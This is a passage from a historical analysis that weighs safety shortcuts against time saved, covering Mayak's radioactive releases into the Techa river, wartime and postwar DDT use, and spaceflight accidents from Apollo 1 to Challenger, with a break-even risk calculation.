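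Errors in dose affect the estimated risk per unit of dose more than the estimated number of deaths. In one revision, Krestinina's colleagues raised the villagers' average marrow dose from 300 to 420 mGy. For the same 72 leukaemia cases, the excess relative risk per 100 mGy fell from 0.51 to 0.22. The estimated number of cases caused by radiation fell much less, from about 44 to 35, because the higher dose partly offset the lower risk per unit of dose.

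### Before and after the first bomb

| Date | Event | Time from the first test |
|---|---|---|
| June 1948 | First reactor starts | 14 months before |
| December 1948 | Separation plant opens | 8 months before |
| January to March 1949 | Crews unload and repair the reactor | 5 to 7 months before |
| 1949 | Reactor workers' average dose peaks at about 940 mGy | Year of the test |
| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet nuclear test | |
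| December 1949 to November 1951 | About 98 percent of the river releases | 3 to 27 months after |
| 1951 | Separation workers' average dose peaks at about 1,130 mGy | About 2 years after |
| Late 1951 | Accidents release about half the river total | Over 2 years after |
| 1953 | Larger tank store opens and officials ban river water | About 4 years after |
| September 1957 | Waste tank explodes | 8 years after |
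| Spring 1967 | Wind spreads dust from Lake Karachay | Nearly 18 years after |

Almost all the waste that harmed the villagers entered the Techa after the first bomb test, too late to have sped up the bomb. By the dates that Standring and colleagues give, at most about 2 percent of the river waste, or some 50,000 curies, entered before the test. If deaths were proportional to releases, about two of the roughly 120 cancer deaths attributed above to radiation came from that earlier waste.

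The early releases are the least well documented, but they cannot have been very large. The separation plant had been open for less than nine months, and its fuel came from a single reactor that had been shut for two of those months. The plant added more reactors from 1950.

The later releases might have hastened later bombs. By a common estimate, the Soviet Union had about five warheads in 1950 and 25 in 1951, and a government that feared an attack would have valued the extra 20. But according to Degteva and colleagues, accidents in late 1951 caused about half of all the releases. Those accidents produced no plutonium, and neither did the delay in warning the villagers, which only helped to keep the plant secret.

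The workers' doses are divided more evenly between the periods before and after the test. The reactor crews were in most danger in 1949, the year of the test. If their exposure had been steady all year, two-thirds of it would have come before the end of August, and the share was probably larger because they repaired the reactor months before the test. Waiting for a second load of uranium could have taken many months, so the work that exposed these crews probably did bring the bomb forward. Workers at the separation plant had their worst year after the test.

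### What storing the waste would have cost in time

Nobody seems to have recorded how long it would have taken to build enough tanks to keep the waste out of the river, but a rough estimate is possible. The foreword to the report by Kossenko and colleagues says that the plant discharged waste containing less than a millicurie per litre. At one millicurie per litre, 50,000 curies would take up 50,000 cubic metres. Construction crews at Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State, built 64 underground tanks in 1943 and 1944 that together could hold about twice that volume.

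If Mayak's waste was more dilute, the plant would have needed more tanks or a way to concentrate the waste first. It seems to have introduced a process that cut the waste's volume about a hundredfold only around 1953.

The estimated delay from building waste tanks at Mayak depends mostly on when planning started. Building work on the site began in late 1945, and the separation plant produced no waste until December 1948, so builders could have worked on the tanks alongside the rest of the plant. If the tanks had used 5 percent of the labour over 30 months, and labour was what limited progress, the bomb would have been six weeks late. If managers had started only when they saw the contamination, and had stopped separating plutonium until the tanks were ready, the delay could have been nearly two years, roughly the time between the survey in 1951 and the opening of the new store.

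The plant also had a quicker option, which was to use Lake Karachay from the beginning. It switched to the lake within months of the river survey. Starting there would have spared the villagers most of their dose and probably delayed the plant by a few weeks. Neither option was harmless, as the dust of 1967 and the explosion of 1957 showed, but both would have kept the waste out of people's drinking water while the plant raced to make its first bomb.

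### The comparison with Hanford

Hanford's builders worked under similar pressure because American officials feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Construction began in 1943, and the plant delivered its first plutonium in early 1945. This was faster than Mayak, even though Hanford stored its most radioactive waste. Much of the difference in speed is explained by the United States being much richer and not having just fought a war on its own soil. Still, Hanford is evidence that a plant could produce plutonium quickly while keeping this waste out of a river.

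Hanford caused serious pollution too. Its reactors released radioactive cooling water into the Columbia River, which carries several hundred times as much water as the Techa. Its separation plants released more than half a million curies of radioactive iodine into the air in 1945 alone, because operators dissolved the fuel before much of the iodine had decayed. This traded safety for speed. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so another 40 days of cooling would have cut the releases by about 97 percent. The wait would have delayed the first plutonium by 40 days, but later batches could have followed at the normal rate. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study later examined 3,440 people who had been young children nearby and found no link between their iodine dose and thyroid disease, although it could not rule out a small effect.

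The two plants also had almost the same official dose limit for workers in the 1940s, about 1 mGy a day, and Hanford mostly kept to it. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* describes Mayak workers' average external doses as substantially larger than those at Hanford. The difference came from how managers enforced the limit, including whether they stopped work when someone reached it.

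Many of Hanford's tanks eventually leaked into the ground, but comparing the two plants suggests that Mayak could have avoided most of the harm it did to villagers without losing much time.

### What an earlier bomb was worth

Even if cutting safety brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year, the value of that year is much harder to estimate than the number of cancers. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who began working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948, later recalled believing that a balance of power was essential to peace. By 1949 the United States had roughly 200 atomic bombs and plans to use them on Soviet cities. On this view, ending the American monopoly protected the Soviet Union and made both sides more careful. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued more generally that war is less likely between states that both have nuclear weapons.

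The exact date of the first Soviet atomic test probably did not matter much. The American atomic monopoly had not stopped Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948, and the United States had not used it to attack the Soviet Union. The historian David Holloway argues that American atomic weapons made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look weak. The test in August 1949 also gave the Soviet Union very little immediate military power. It had few bombs for the next year or two, and its bombers could reach most of the United States only on one-way flights.

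Getting the bomb earlier may have made the Soviet Union less safe. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test, and the surprise helped persuade President Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Some historians also think that having the bomb encouraged Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of the South that June, though the communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea may have influenced him more. However, the race for a hydrogen bomb had begun before the test. Cochran and Norris date the Soviet research group on that weapon to June 1948, more than a year earlier.

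The verdict therefore depends partly on whose benefit counts. For the Soviet leadership, the early bomb was plausibly a benefit with avoidable harm, since the reactor repairs probably saved months and Stalin badly wanted the weapon. For the American government, an earlier Soviet bomb was a loss. The villagers on the Techa may have shared in any protection the bomb gave their country, but they would have had almost the same protection if the plant had stored its waste. Dumping the waste in the river was close to a false trade-off, because it did little to speed up the first bomb.

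## Ecological and medical evidence on wartime DDT

The American army adopted the insecticide DDT in 1943, within months of receiving its first sample. As at Mayak, much of the harm came later, after the war, when farmers and householders sprayed far more DDT than the armies had. People often judge the wartime and postwar use together, and their verdicts have changed as new evidence arrived.

### Why the Allies wanted it

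DDT holds open the channels that let sodium into an insect's nerve cells, so the nerves keep firing. Simmons (1945), in *How Magic Is DDT?*, reported that mosquitoes seem normal for about twenty minutes after touching it, then fly in erratic circles, drop to the floor and die several hours later. DDT breaks down slowly, so a treated wall or shirt goes on killing insects for weeks. DDT powder kept a soldier free of lice for more than a month, compared with about a week for MYL, the army's earlier louse powder.

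Simmons, who ran preventive medicine for the American army, explained that the army was also running short of insecticides. Its louse powder, MYL, depended on pyrethrum, which is made from flowers, and the crop had failed in Kenya, the main supplier. The war had cut off rotenone, another plant poison, from the Dutch East Indies. The shortage mattered because body lice carry typhus, which had killed millions in eastern Europe during and after the First World War.

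The Swiss company Geigy sent a sample of DDT to New York in the autumn of 1942. The army added DDT to its supply lists in May 1943, according to *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy*. Simmons called the first safety tests "somewhat alarming", because laboratory animals that ate large amounts had convulsions or died. In further tests, researchers soon found the dry powder safe on human skin, but they did not clear other uses, such as oily sprays, until the end of 1943. Geigy boasted in a 1944 press release, *Now It Can Be Told*, that scientists had done eight years' research in two, but two years was too short to learn what DDT does over ten.

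### The typhus epidemic in Naples

Soldiers and prisoners brought typhus to Naples in 1943, and it spread among people crowded into air-raid shelters. *Typhus Fever in Italy, 1943-1945, and Its Control with Louse Powder* (Soper, Davis and colleagues, 1947) records 2,020 cases and 429 deaths in and around the city between July 1943 and May 1944. Soper led a Rockefeller Foundation team that began dusting people with louse powder on 15 December. Workers pumped the powder inside people's clothes without undressing them. They started with train passengers and the families and neighbours of known patients, and opened public dusting stations from 28 December. By the end of May they had dusted people three million times.

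Soper and colleagues credited the early results against typhus at Naples to MYL, which their teams used for most of the early work, although DDT usually gets the credit. *Looking Backward, Looking Forward*, a history of mosquito control, calls DDT's effect there "miraculous". The team's *Report on the Control of Typhus in Naples, Italy* says that official figures showed no DDT in the army's local stores at the start, and that locally mixed DDT became available only on 27 December. At about that time, workers also discovered that many tins of supposed MYL contained DDT, so nobody can divide the credit exactly between the two.

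The dates are more informative. This table uses Soper and colleagues' figures for civilians in the city, though the dustings include some at stations outside it.

| Week ending | People who fell ill | Cases reported | Dustings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 1943 | 224 | 115 | 8,864 |
| 2 January 1944 | 189 | 199 | 38,491 |
| 9 January | 137 | 237 | 228,174 |
| 16 January | 143 | 153 | 435,721 |
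| 23 January | 117 | 116 | 353,870 |
| 30 January | 64 | 130 | 217,398 |
| 6 February | 43 | 75 | 198,829 |

Typhus symptoms appear about 10 to 12 days after infection, so most people who fell ill in the peak week, ending 26 December, had caught it before dusting began. Those who fell ill the following week had mostly caught it between 15 and 23 December, when the team had done only about 9,000 dustings in a city of up to a million people. The public stations could not have reduced new illnesses much before the second week of January, and by then the weekly number had fallen by about 40 percent.

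Soper and colleagues thought the early dusting worked because it reached the people around known patients. They calculated how many patients on each day were ill but not yet isolated or dusted, and found that this number peaked about 15 days after the dusting of contacts began. But this number would have fallen as teams found and treated more patients, even if the disease had kept spreading at the same rate.

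Their best example is Fuorigrotta, a district of 11,000 people, where the number of such patients had been growing by 17.2 percent a day. At that rate there would have been 368 by 9 January, but there were 17. This suggests that dusting helped, but an epidemic also slows by itself once it has infected the people most exposed to it, and the researchers had no similar undusted district for comparison. They conceded that they could not prove dusting was wholly responsible.

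Mass dusting probably contributed more to the later fall, from about 140 new illnesses a week in mid-January to 43 in early February. At the time, it may have seemed to have caused the whole decline because cases were reported some time after people fell ill. Reported cases peaked in the week ending 9 January, just as the dusting stations became busy. On 13 January a news dispatch, *Typhus in Naples*, still described the epidemic as "raging".

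Bailey (2022), in *Ends and Means*, argues that DDT was one of many measures, alongside contact tracing, quarantine and other insecticides. He argues that military and commercial interests helped spread the simpler story that credits DDT alone. He calculates that typhus infected at most 0.27 percent of the city's people. That low figure could mean the campaign stopped a catastrophe early or the danger was smaller than officials feared.

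The team in Naples could probably have managed without DDT by continuing to use MYL. The army's depot there held 500,000 to 600,000 two-ounce tins, enough for roughly 1.25 to 1.5 million dustings at about 20 people per pound of powder. The campaign had reached 1.29 million dustings by the end of January, when the epidemic was well past its peak. Supplies would have been tight, however, because some of those tins actually held DDT and the army needed MYL for its own soldiers.

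DDT was more valuable for the larger job that followed. By early 1945, Simmons wrote, the army was planning to delouse about 18 million people displaced by the war. Because pyrethrum was scarce, that would have been hard to do with a powder that wore off in a week.

### Malaria among troops

Malaria caused about 500,000 hospital admissions in the American army during the war, according to the U.S. Army Medical Department's *Preventive Medicine in World War II* (1963). In two months of the 1943 Sicilian campaign, malaria hospitalized 21,482 American soldiers, compared with 17,375 admitted with wounds. Many cases relapsed. *Malaria Post Infection World War II* (2026) reports 3,334 malaria evacuations from the South Pacific to the United States in 1943.

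DDT seems to have been a useful late addition to a wartime malaria campaign that was already working. In 1944 Time's *Down with Malaria* reported that the malaria rate in New Guinea had fallen by 95 percent in a year, and credited the drug Atabrine, along with screens, long sleeves, repellents and drainage. Most of that improvement probably came from measures other than DDT, because the first field trial of spraying it inside houses against malaria mosquitoes began only on 17 May 1944, in Italy. DDT's absence from Time's list is only weak evidence for this, since military censors had kept the name out of the press that spring. The army's official history credits both Atabrine and DDT with the war's great advances against malaria.

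### What scientists knew in 1945

Simmons warned early in 1945 that DDT might be "a double-edged sword" that killed valuable insects and upset the balance between species. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1945) published a longer warning on 22 August, in which its research director, Clarence Cottam, said the military need had been so urgent that DDT's "effects on other organisms had to be overlooked". The agency added that unrestricted use could do more harm than good by killing the insects and birds that eat pests.

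In *DDT*, Cottam and Higgins (1946) collected the field trials behind these warnings. In a Pennsylvania forest sprayed from the air with 5 pounds per acre, the bird population fell from about 3.2 per acre to 0.5 within two weeks. Fish were much more sensitive than birds. At 2 pounds per acre, birds in a Maryland forest showed no measurable effect, but fish in the river died. After aircraft sprayed a New Jersey beach with about half a pound per acre, an estimated 100,000 small fish lay dead along five miles of shore.

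Cottam and Higgins advised using no more than a fifth of a pound of DDT per acre near fish. That limit may have been too high, because half as much had killed 43 percent of the fish in one of their test ponds. They expected the worst damage on farmland, where spraying would be heavy and repeated, but the experiments there were planned for 1946.

In one test, researchers sprayed 17 nests containing eggs with DDT, left 17 others unsprayed and found no difference in hatching. The test reasonably checked whether DDT on the shell harmed the egg, but the result was falsely reassuring because DDT's main effect on birds' eggs turned out to come through the mother's food, over a much longer period.

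### The release for civilian sale

On the same day as Cottam's warning, a dispatch from Washington promised Americans enough DDT to rid every home of flies and mosquitoes. The dispatch, printed in the Ashburton Guardian as *Death to Flies* (1945), added that the government would lift all production controls on 31 August. Time later reported that the army and the Public Health Service had also urged caution, but the public sprayed closets, kitchens and pets. Enthusiastic publicity probably encouraged this. According to American Heritage's *The Deadly Dust*, a clipping service gathered nearly 21,000 press items about DDT in 18 months, few of which expressed doubts.

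The case for general sale was much weaker than the case for military use. Army doctors in 1943 were trying to protect soldiers and refugees from epidemics, and other insecticides were running out. By late August 1945 Japan had agreed to surrender, and factories were making enough DDT for civilians. The government could have reserved DDT for disease control and emergencies while biologists finished the farmland trials.

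That caution would have delayed a chemical that could have helped to supply food and fibre. What Is Missing?, an online memorial to vanished species, quotes the writer Kenneth Davis on the world's "desperate need" for both in 1945. Waiting a year or two might have led to lower doses and rules against spraying near water, but it would not have revealed some of the worst effects, including the harm to birds of prey.

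### What came to light later

Insect resistance was the first problem to appear. A few insects in any large population can survive DDT, and when spraying kills the rest, the survivors produce the next generation. Houseflies in Europe had become resistant by 1947, and in the winter of 1950–51 American army doctors in Korea found body lice that DDT powder no longer killed. Sports Illustrated's *The Deadly Spray* (1960) reported that farmers responded by demanding stronger poisons.

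The damage to birds of prey took two decades to explain. Animals convert DDT into a related compound, DDE, which collects in their fat, so a falcon accumulates DDE from every bird it eats. DDE reduces the calcium that reaches the eggshell, and thin shells break in the nest. In 1967 the British ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe compared eggs in old collections and found that, from about 1947, peregrine shells were nearly a fifth lighter for their size than before. In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned almost all domestic uses of DDT, with exceptions for public health.

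The evidence on cancer is still disputed. *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer*, a 2020 review, counts more than 500 epidemiological studies of DDT or DDE and breast cancer, with inconsistent results. Most of the studies measured the chemicals in women's blood at diagnosis, often decades after the relevant exposure. *State of the evidence 2017* contrasts a Tunisian study, which found nearly ten times the odds of breast cancer in women with high DDE, with one on Long Island that found no link. The Tunisian estimate was very imprecise (confidence interval 1.8 to 63).

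A Californian project avoided the problem of late measurement by storing blood taken from about 20,500 pregnant women when DDT was in heavy use. *DDT and Breast Cancer in Young Women* (Cohn, Wolff and colleagues, 2007) matched 129 of these women who developed breast cancer before age 50 with women of the same birth year who had not. Among women born after 1931, who were children when DDT went on general sale, those in the highest third of exposure had about five times the risk.

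In *DDT and Breast Cancer*, Tarone (2008) objected that this result appeared only after the researchers restricted the analysis to younger women and adjusted it for a second form of DDT. Without that adjustment, there was no significant increase. In a second letter, *DDT and Breast Cancer Trends*, he argued that national breast cancer rates had not followed the pattern such a large effect would produce.

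Later follow-up of the women's daughters supports an effect of early exposure. *Environmental exposures during windows of susceptibility for breast cancer*, a 2019 review, reports that breast cancer risk up to age 52 was nearly four times as high in daughters of highly exposed mothers as in daughters of mothers with low exposure. In 2021 the project's researchers linked grandmothers' exposure to obesity and early first periods in their granddaughters, both of which are associated with later breast cancer. These results all come from one group of Californian families, so they need confirmation elsewhere, but the early blood samples make them harder to dismiss than the older studies.

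### Did restricting DDT cost lives to malaria?

House spraying with DDT helped to cut Sri Lanka's malaria cases from about 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The country stopped spraying because the disease seemed to be beaten, and in 1969 it had more than 500,000 cases. Critics of the restrictions on DDT often cite this resurgence, but Sri Lanka had stopped spraying several years before the American ban. Its mosquitoes later became resistant to DDT, and the country switched to another insecticide.

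South Africa is a better example for the critics. It replaced DDT with newer insecticides in 1996, partly for environmental reasons. A mosquito species resistant to the replacements then returned, and annual malaria cases rose from roughly 10,000 to more than 60,000 in 2000. Cases fell steeply after the country brought DDT back, although it also introduced a better drug at about the same time. Manuel (2007), in *DDT and Breast Cancer Revisited*, notes that few substitutes are as cheap or effective against the disease.

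Defenders of the restrictions point out that they still allowed DDT to be used for disease control. The American ban did not stop manufacturers exporting DDT, and the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lived pollutants, lets countries use it against disease-carrying insects where they lack safe, effective and affordable alternatives. According to the historian Elena Conis, whose book The New Republic reviewed, the late-1990s campaign to bring back DDT originated with the tobacco industry. This is a good reason to distrust the campaign's claims about millions of deaths, but it does not account for what happened in South Africa.

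The ban on American farm use of DDT probably caused few malaria deaths, but pressure on poorer countries to give up indoor spraying probably did cause some. Heavy farm use also made DDT less useful to health workers, because it exposed mosquitoes to the chemical over huge areas and bred resistance.

### How the date changes the verdict

| Date of judgment | New evidence | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
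| 1944 | Typhus falling in Naples, no poisonings seen there | An almost unmixed benefit |
| 1946 | Dead fish, and dead birds at high doses | A benefit if people use it sparingly |
| 1972 | Resistant insects and thin eggshells | Farm use does more harm than it is worth |
| 2000s | Malaria's return in South Africa | Indoor spraying is still worthwhile in some places |
| Since 2007 | Breast cancer in women exposed early in life | The harm to people may be larger than it seemed |

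Early verdicts on a rushed technology will often be too favourable, because people usually hurry for a benefit they expect soon, while some harms take decades to appear. In 1944, for example, nobody could have counted cancers in women who had not yet been born. Later evidence can also make a verdict more favourable, as when malaria's return in South Africa showed that DDT was still useful for a purpose many people had thought obsolete.

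People judging a decision long afterward can also blame the wrong one. At 20 dustings per pound, the three million dustings in Naples required about 150,000 pounds of powder. Even if all of it had been DDT powder, which was 10 percent DDT, the city would have received only 15,000 pounds of the chemical. A Canadian forest trial in 1945 covered 100 square miles at a planned rate of one pound per acre, or 64,000 pounds in total. Americans used more than a billion pounds before the ban.

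The emergency use of DDT therefore brought a benefit with few known harms, although the Naples figures do not prove that it was decisive. The general release helped farmers but also caused avoidable harm. The government already had evidence in August 1945 that careless spraying killed fish and birds, and it no longer had a war to justify the hurry.

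## Accident inquiries and lost time in spaceflight

The harm from a spacecraft accident is obvious at once, whereas DDT's took decades to appear. After an accident, the programme stops, investigators look for the cause, and launch records give the date of the next crewed flight. This makes spaceflight a good place to check whether shortcuts saved time.

Under the net-value formula, ignoring direct harm, a shortcut loses time on average when the added chance of an accident, p, is greater than s/D, where s is the months saved and D is the length of the stand-down in months. For example, a shortcut that saves one month but risks a 20-month stand-down loses time on average if it raises the chance of an accident by more than 5 percentage points. The last column of this table gives that break-even point for three fatal accidents.

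| Accident | Shortcut | Deadline | Deaths | Months to next crewed flight | Break-even risk per month saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, January 1967 | Rehearsing in high-pressure oxygen without fire precautions | Moon landing by the end of 1969 | 3 | 21 | 4.8% |
| Soyuz 1, April 1967 | Launching a crew after three failed uncrewed tests | May Day and the American lead | 1 | 18 | 5.6% |
| Challenger, January 1986 | Launching in the cold with a known fault in the booster joints | 15 flights planned for 1986 | 7 | 32 | 3.1% |

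### The Apollo 1 fire

A cabin fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee as they rehearsed a countdown on the launch pad, about a month before the first crewed Apollo flight was due. The ground crew needed five minutes to get through the three hatches, according to NASA.

The cabin contained pure oxygen at 16 pounds per square inch (psi), slightly above the outside air pressure, so that engineers could check it for leaks. George Low, who took over the spacecraft programme after the fire, explains in *The Spaceships* that most nonmetallic materials burn explosively in pure oxygen at that pressure. In space the cabin would have held oxygen at only 5 psi, where they burn much as they do in ordinary air. Engineers had also let too much Velcro, plastic and rubber build up inside.

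Probably no one deliberately traded fire safety for speed. Managers mostly failed to notice the danger, although the crew had complained about flammable material the previous summer. Low wrote that "we had all been blind to this problem". The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) says that neither NASA nor its contractor had recognised the test as hazardous. Staff therefore did not follow the usual safety procedures, according to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site.

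Apollo probably saved little time by not dealing with the fire danger earlier. According to *Race with the Decade*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Apollo spacecraft, a board set up in September 1967 tested different atmospheres. By March 1968 it had chosen a mixture of 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen for the launch pad, which required no structural changes to the spacecraft. Engineers could have run the same six months of tests while the factory was building the first capsules. A new hatch and safer materials would have taken longer, but they too would have been easier to introduce before production began.

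### Soyuz 1

When Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967, the Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years, while American astronauts had made ten Gemini flights. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes pressure from Soviet leaders for a success around May Day. They wanted a second Soyuz to launch a day later with three men and dock with Komarov's, so that two of the men could move to his craft.

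All three uncrewed tests had failed. The first spacecraft was lost during re-entry, the second's rocket blew up on the launch pad, and the third sank in a lake with a hole in its heat shield. Most of the engineers that chief designer Vasilii Mishin consulted still recommended going straight to a crewed flight. One dissenter wanted more tests of the heat shield, but nobody objected to the parachutes.

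Komarov died because his parachutes failed. According to The Space Review, the official conclusion was that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the main parachute's container and jammed the parachute inside. The small parachute that should have pulled it out stayed attached, and the reserve parachute tangled with the small one. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour. The second Soyuz almost certainly had the same fault. Controllers had cancelled its launch because of Komarov's other problems in orbit; otherwise, its three cosmonauts would probably have died too.

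Another uncrewed flight might well have revealed the fault, though not with certainty. The fault did not show up in the third test because the hole in the capsule let the pressure equalise. It did not show up in at least four drop tests either, which investigators put down to chance. The earlier test launches came two to eight weeks apart, so another might have taken about two months. The stand-down after the accident lasted 18 months, so skipping a two-month test made sense only if it raised the chance of a fatal accident by less than 11 percentage points. After three failures in three attempts, nobody had good reason to believe the added risk was that low.

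The Soviet Union then flew several uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft before risking another crew, so it did the testing it had skipped anyway. Cosmonauts carried out the planned docking and transfer in January 1969, 21 months late. Launching Komarov had added risk without saving time, and this was foreseeable from the results of the first three tests.

### Challenger

Each of the Space Shuttle's two boosters was a stack of segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. In a 1977 test, pressure bent the metal parts of a joint apart, opening a gap that the rings had to fill almost instantly. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so low temperatures made a leak more likely. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch.

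The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, says that Thiokol executives and Marshall managers rejected calls for a delay. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the original advice. The Commission also investigated rumours of outside pressure to launch and found no evidence for them.

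Waiting for warmer weather would probably have taken a few days. The stand-down lasted 975 days, so saving one day was worthwhile only if it added less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the shuttle. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated from earlier flights' O-ring data that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. The extra 11 percentage points imply an expected delay of about 107 days. Nobody made this calculation before the launch, although the data for it existed.

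Even a 2 percent risk per flight would have been too high, because over the 15 flights planned for 1986 it would have meant a 26 percent chance of at least one disaster. The joint needed a new design, and the best time to change it was before the shuttle first flew. The commission reports that Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, recommended a redesign in October 1977, three and a half years before the first flight. Problems with the main engines and heat-resistant tiles were already delaying the shuttle, so engineers could probably have changed the joint without adding to the delay.

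The push to fly more often was also self-defeating. NASA had published a plan for 24 flights a year by 1990, but the commission found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the system and that 15 flights in 1986 would probably have been impossible. Crews were going to run short of training time because the two simulators could prepare astronauts for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Budget cuts had left NASA with 65 percent of the spare parts it needed, so mechanics took parts from other shuttles, which roughly doubled the work of each replacement. Before Challenger's last flight, they borrowed 45 of about 300 required parts.

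NASA then lost far more flights to the accident than it could have gained by hurrying. If it had settled for six flights a year, it would have flown 16 in the 32 months when it flew none.

### The Nedelin explosion and the N1 Moon rocket

On 24 October 1960 Soviet technicians were repairing an R-16, a new long-range missile, on its launch pad in Kazakhstan while it was full of fuel. Draining it would have added weeks of work, and the commander of the rocket forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, wanted a launch before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. An electrical fault started the second-stage engine, which set fire to the fuel in the stage below. The explosion killed Nedelin and at least 73 other people. Some estimates of the total are above 120.

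The next R-16 launch came in February 1961, a little over three months after the accident. If skipping the draining saved one month, the break-even risk was about 30 percent, so on time alone the shortcut looks far more acceptable than the American ones. This is a serious limitation of the break-even test, because a government that can keep an accident secret and quickly replace the people it killed may lose little time, however many died.

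The N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, had 30 engines in its first stage. Its designers decided not to build a test stand large enough to fire the whole stage on the ground, which saved time and money. The factory test-fired two engines from each batch of six and sent the other four to fly untested, because some of their valves could work only once. If each engine had a 99 percent chance of working, all 30 would work 74 percent of the time. The rocket could lose a few engines and keep flying, but only if its control system reacted correctly.

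All four N1 launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed during the first stage. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* blames the second failure, in July 1969, on a stray bolt that a technician had overlooked. The bolt entered a fuel-system pump, and one engine exploded. The rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad, and the next attempt came almost two years later. Test-firing on the ground might not have revealed the bolt, but it would have had a better chance of finding the cause of the fourth failure, when pipes burst after several engines shut down together.

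The Soviet government cancelled the N1 in 1974 without a successful flight. Skipping the test stand saved no time in the end, though late funding and rivalry between designers also held the programme back. Even if the N1 had worked in July 1969, the Soviet Union would not have beaten Apollo 11, because its Moon lander was not ready.

### All-up testing and Apollo 8

Some of the risks NASA took saved time. Rocket engineers normally tested a new rocket one stage at a time, with water or other ballast in place of the upper stages. In 1963 George Mueller, the head of NASA's crewed flight programme, ordered "all-up" testing, in which every stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket would be live from its first flight. Editorial commentary on his memo, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963), says that this saved at least several months.

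Wernher von Braun, who led the Saturn V's development, believed it saved much more. He wrote in a chapter of *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that a 1969 landing would otherwise have been impossible, because NASA would have wanted at least ten uncrewed flights first. NASA made two, and eight more at the interval of about two months in Mueller's schedule would have delayed the first landing by 16 months, from July 1969 to November 1970. Von Braun's testimony is fairly persuasive because his team had opposed the idea. Mueller told Smithsonian Magazine that the team had tried to convince Mueller's superiors that it was foolish.

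All-up testing also passes the break-even test easily. If a failed first flight would have stopped work for a year, a method that saved 16 months would have come out ahead even if that failure had been certain. If it saved only four months, it would still have been worthwhile as long as the risk of failure was below 33 percent. The early flights carried no crew, so a failure would have wasted money but killed no one. NASA cut flight tests, but it had already fired complete Saturn V stages on the ground, a step that the N1's designers left out.

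Apollo 8 put its crew in danger. By August 1968 the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, was too late for a test in Earth orbit that December. NASA decided to send three astronauts around the Moon without it. No crew had flown on a Saturn V, and on its previous flight the rocket had shaken badly and lost two engines. Neil Armstrong told the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project (2001) that the plan had seemed "incredibly aggressive", though he supported it.

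According to *The Journey to Tranquility Base* (2019), a schedule history by a former manager of US Air Force satellite projects, Apollo 8 replaced a later test flight in a high Earth orbit. The next three missions flew two months apart, so dropping the test flight probably brought the landing forward from September 1969 to July. NASA could still have met its deadline without Apollo 8, but with less room for a second attempt.

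If the loss of the crew would have stopped Apollo for another 21 months, saving two months was worth an added risk of up to about 9.5 percent. The actual risk is unknown, and one successful flight is little evidence of how large it was. An oxygen tank explosion like Apollo 13's would have killed the crew, because they had no lunar module to use as a lifeboat. NASA limited the danger by preparing for several possible missions and making the final decision only after Apollo 7 had tested the redesigned capsule in October. Apollo 8 was probably a reasonable gamble if the priority was to land before 1970, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for all-up testing.

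### Did the Apollo 1 fire help the Moon landing?

Armstrong called the pause after the Apollo 1 fire "the gift of time". It let NASA rethink its plans as well as repair the spacecraft. He believed the shuttle programme had benefited in the same way after Challenger. *Divine Fire* (Theriot, 2026) argues that the Apollo 1 fire was unnecessary but pivotal to the safety culture behind Apollo's later success.

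*The Journey to Tranquility Base* gives schedules that can be used to test this, though for some of them its author had to infer which flight was planned as the first landing.

| When NASA made the schedule | Planned first landing |
|---|---|
| July 1964 to late 1966 | March 1968 |
| Just before the fire | Last quarter of 1968 |
| May 1967 | October 1968 |
| November 1967 | December 1969 |
| January 1968 | July 1969 |

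The landing took place about eight months later than planned just before the fire, a much shorter delay than the 21 months for which no Apollo crew flew. The fire did not cause all of that eight-month delay. The first lunar module was due in Florida in November 1966 and was already ten weeks late at the time of the fire. According to *Race with the Decade*, it arrived in June 1967, and later modules had an unstable engine and cracks in the metal. But changes made after the fire also delayed the lunar module. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of lunar exploration, says only that the fire delayed the landing by an unknown length of time and gave the scientists time they needed to catch up.

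The stand-down delayed the landing less because the lunar module was late, but that doesn't mean it brought the landing forward, since engineers would have needed the same time to finish the lunar module without the fire. The lunar module's lateness also reduced the value of hurrying the command module, the capsule in which the astronauts died, because saving a month on the capsule gained nothing if it then had to wait for the lunar module. For the landing date, s may have been close to zero, in which case even a small risk of a fire was too high.

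Preventing later accidents is a better argument for the pause. Jerry Woodfill, a NASA engineer, told Universe Today that fireproofing saved Apollo 13 in 1970, when water condensed behind the control panels and could have caused short circuits. This is plausible but uncertain, because Low says engineers had coated electrical connections against moisture before the fire. That coating could burn in oxygen, so the redesign may still have mattered. But Apollo 13 flew after the 1969 deadline, so its survival is not evidence that the fire helped NASA meet that deadline.

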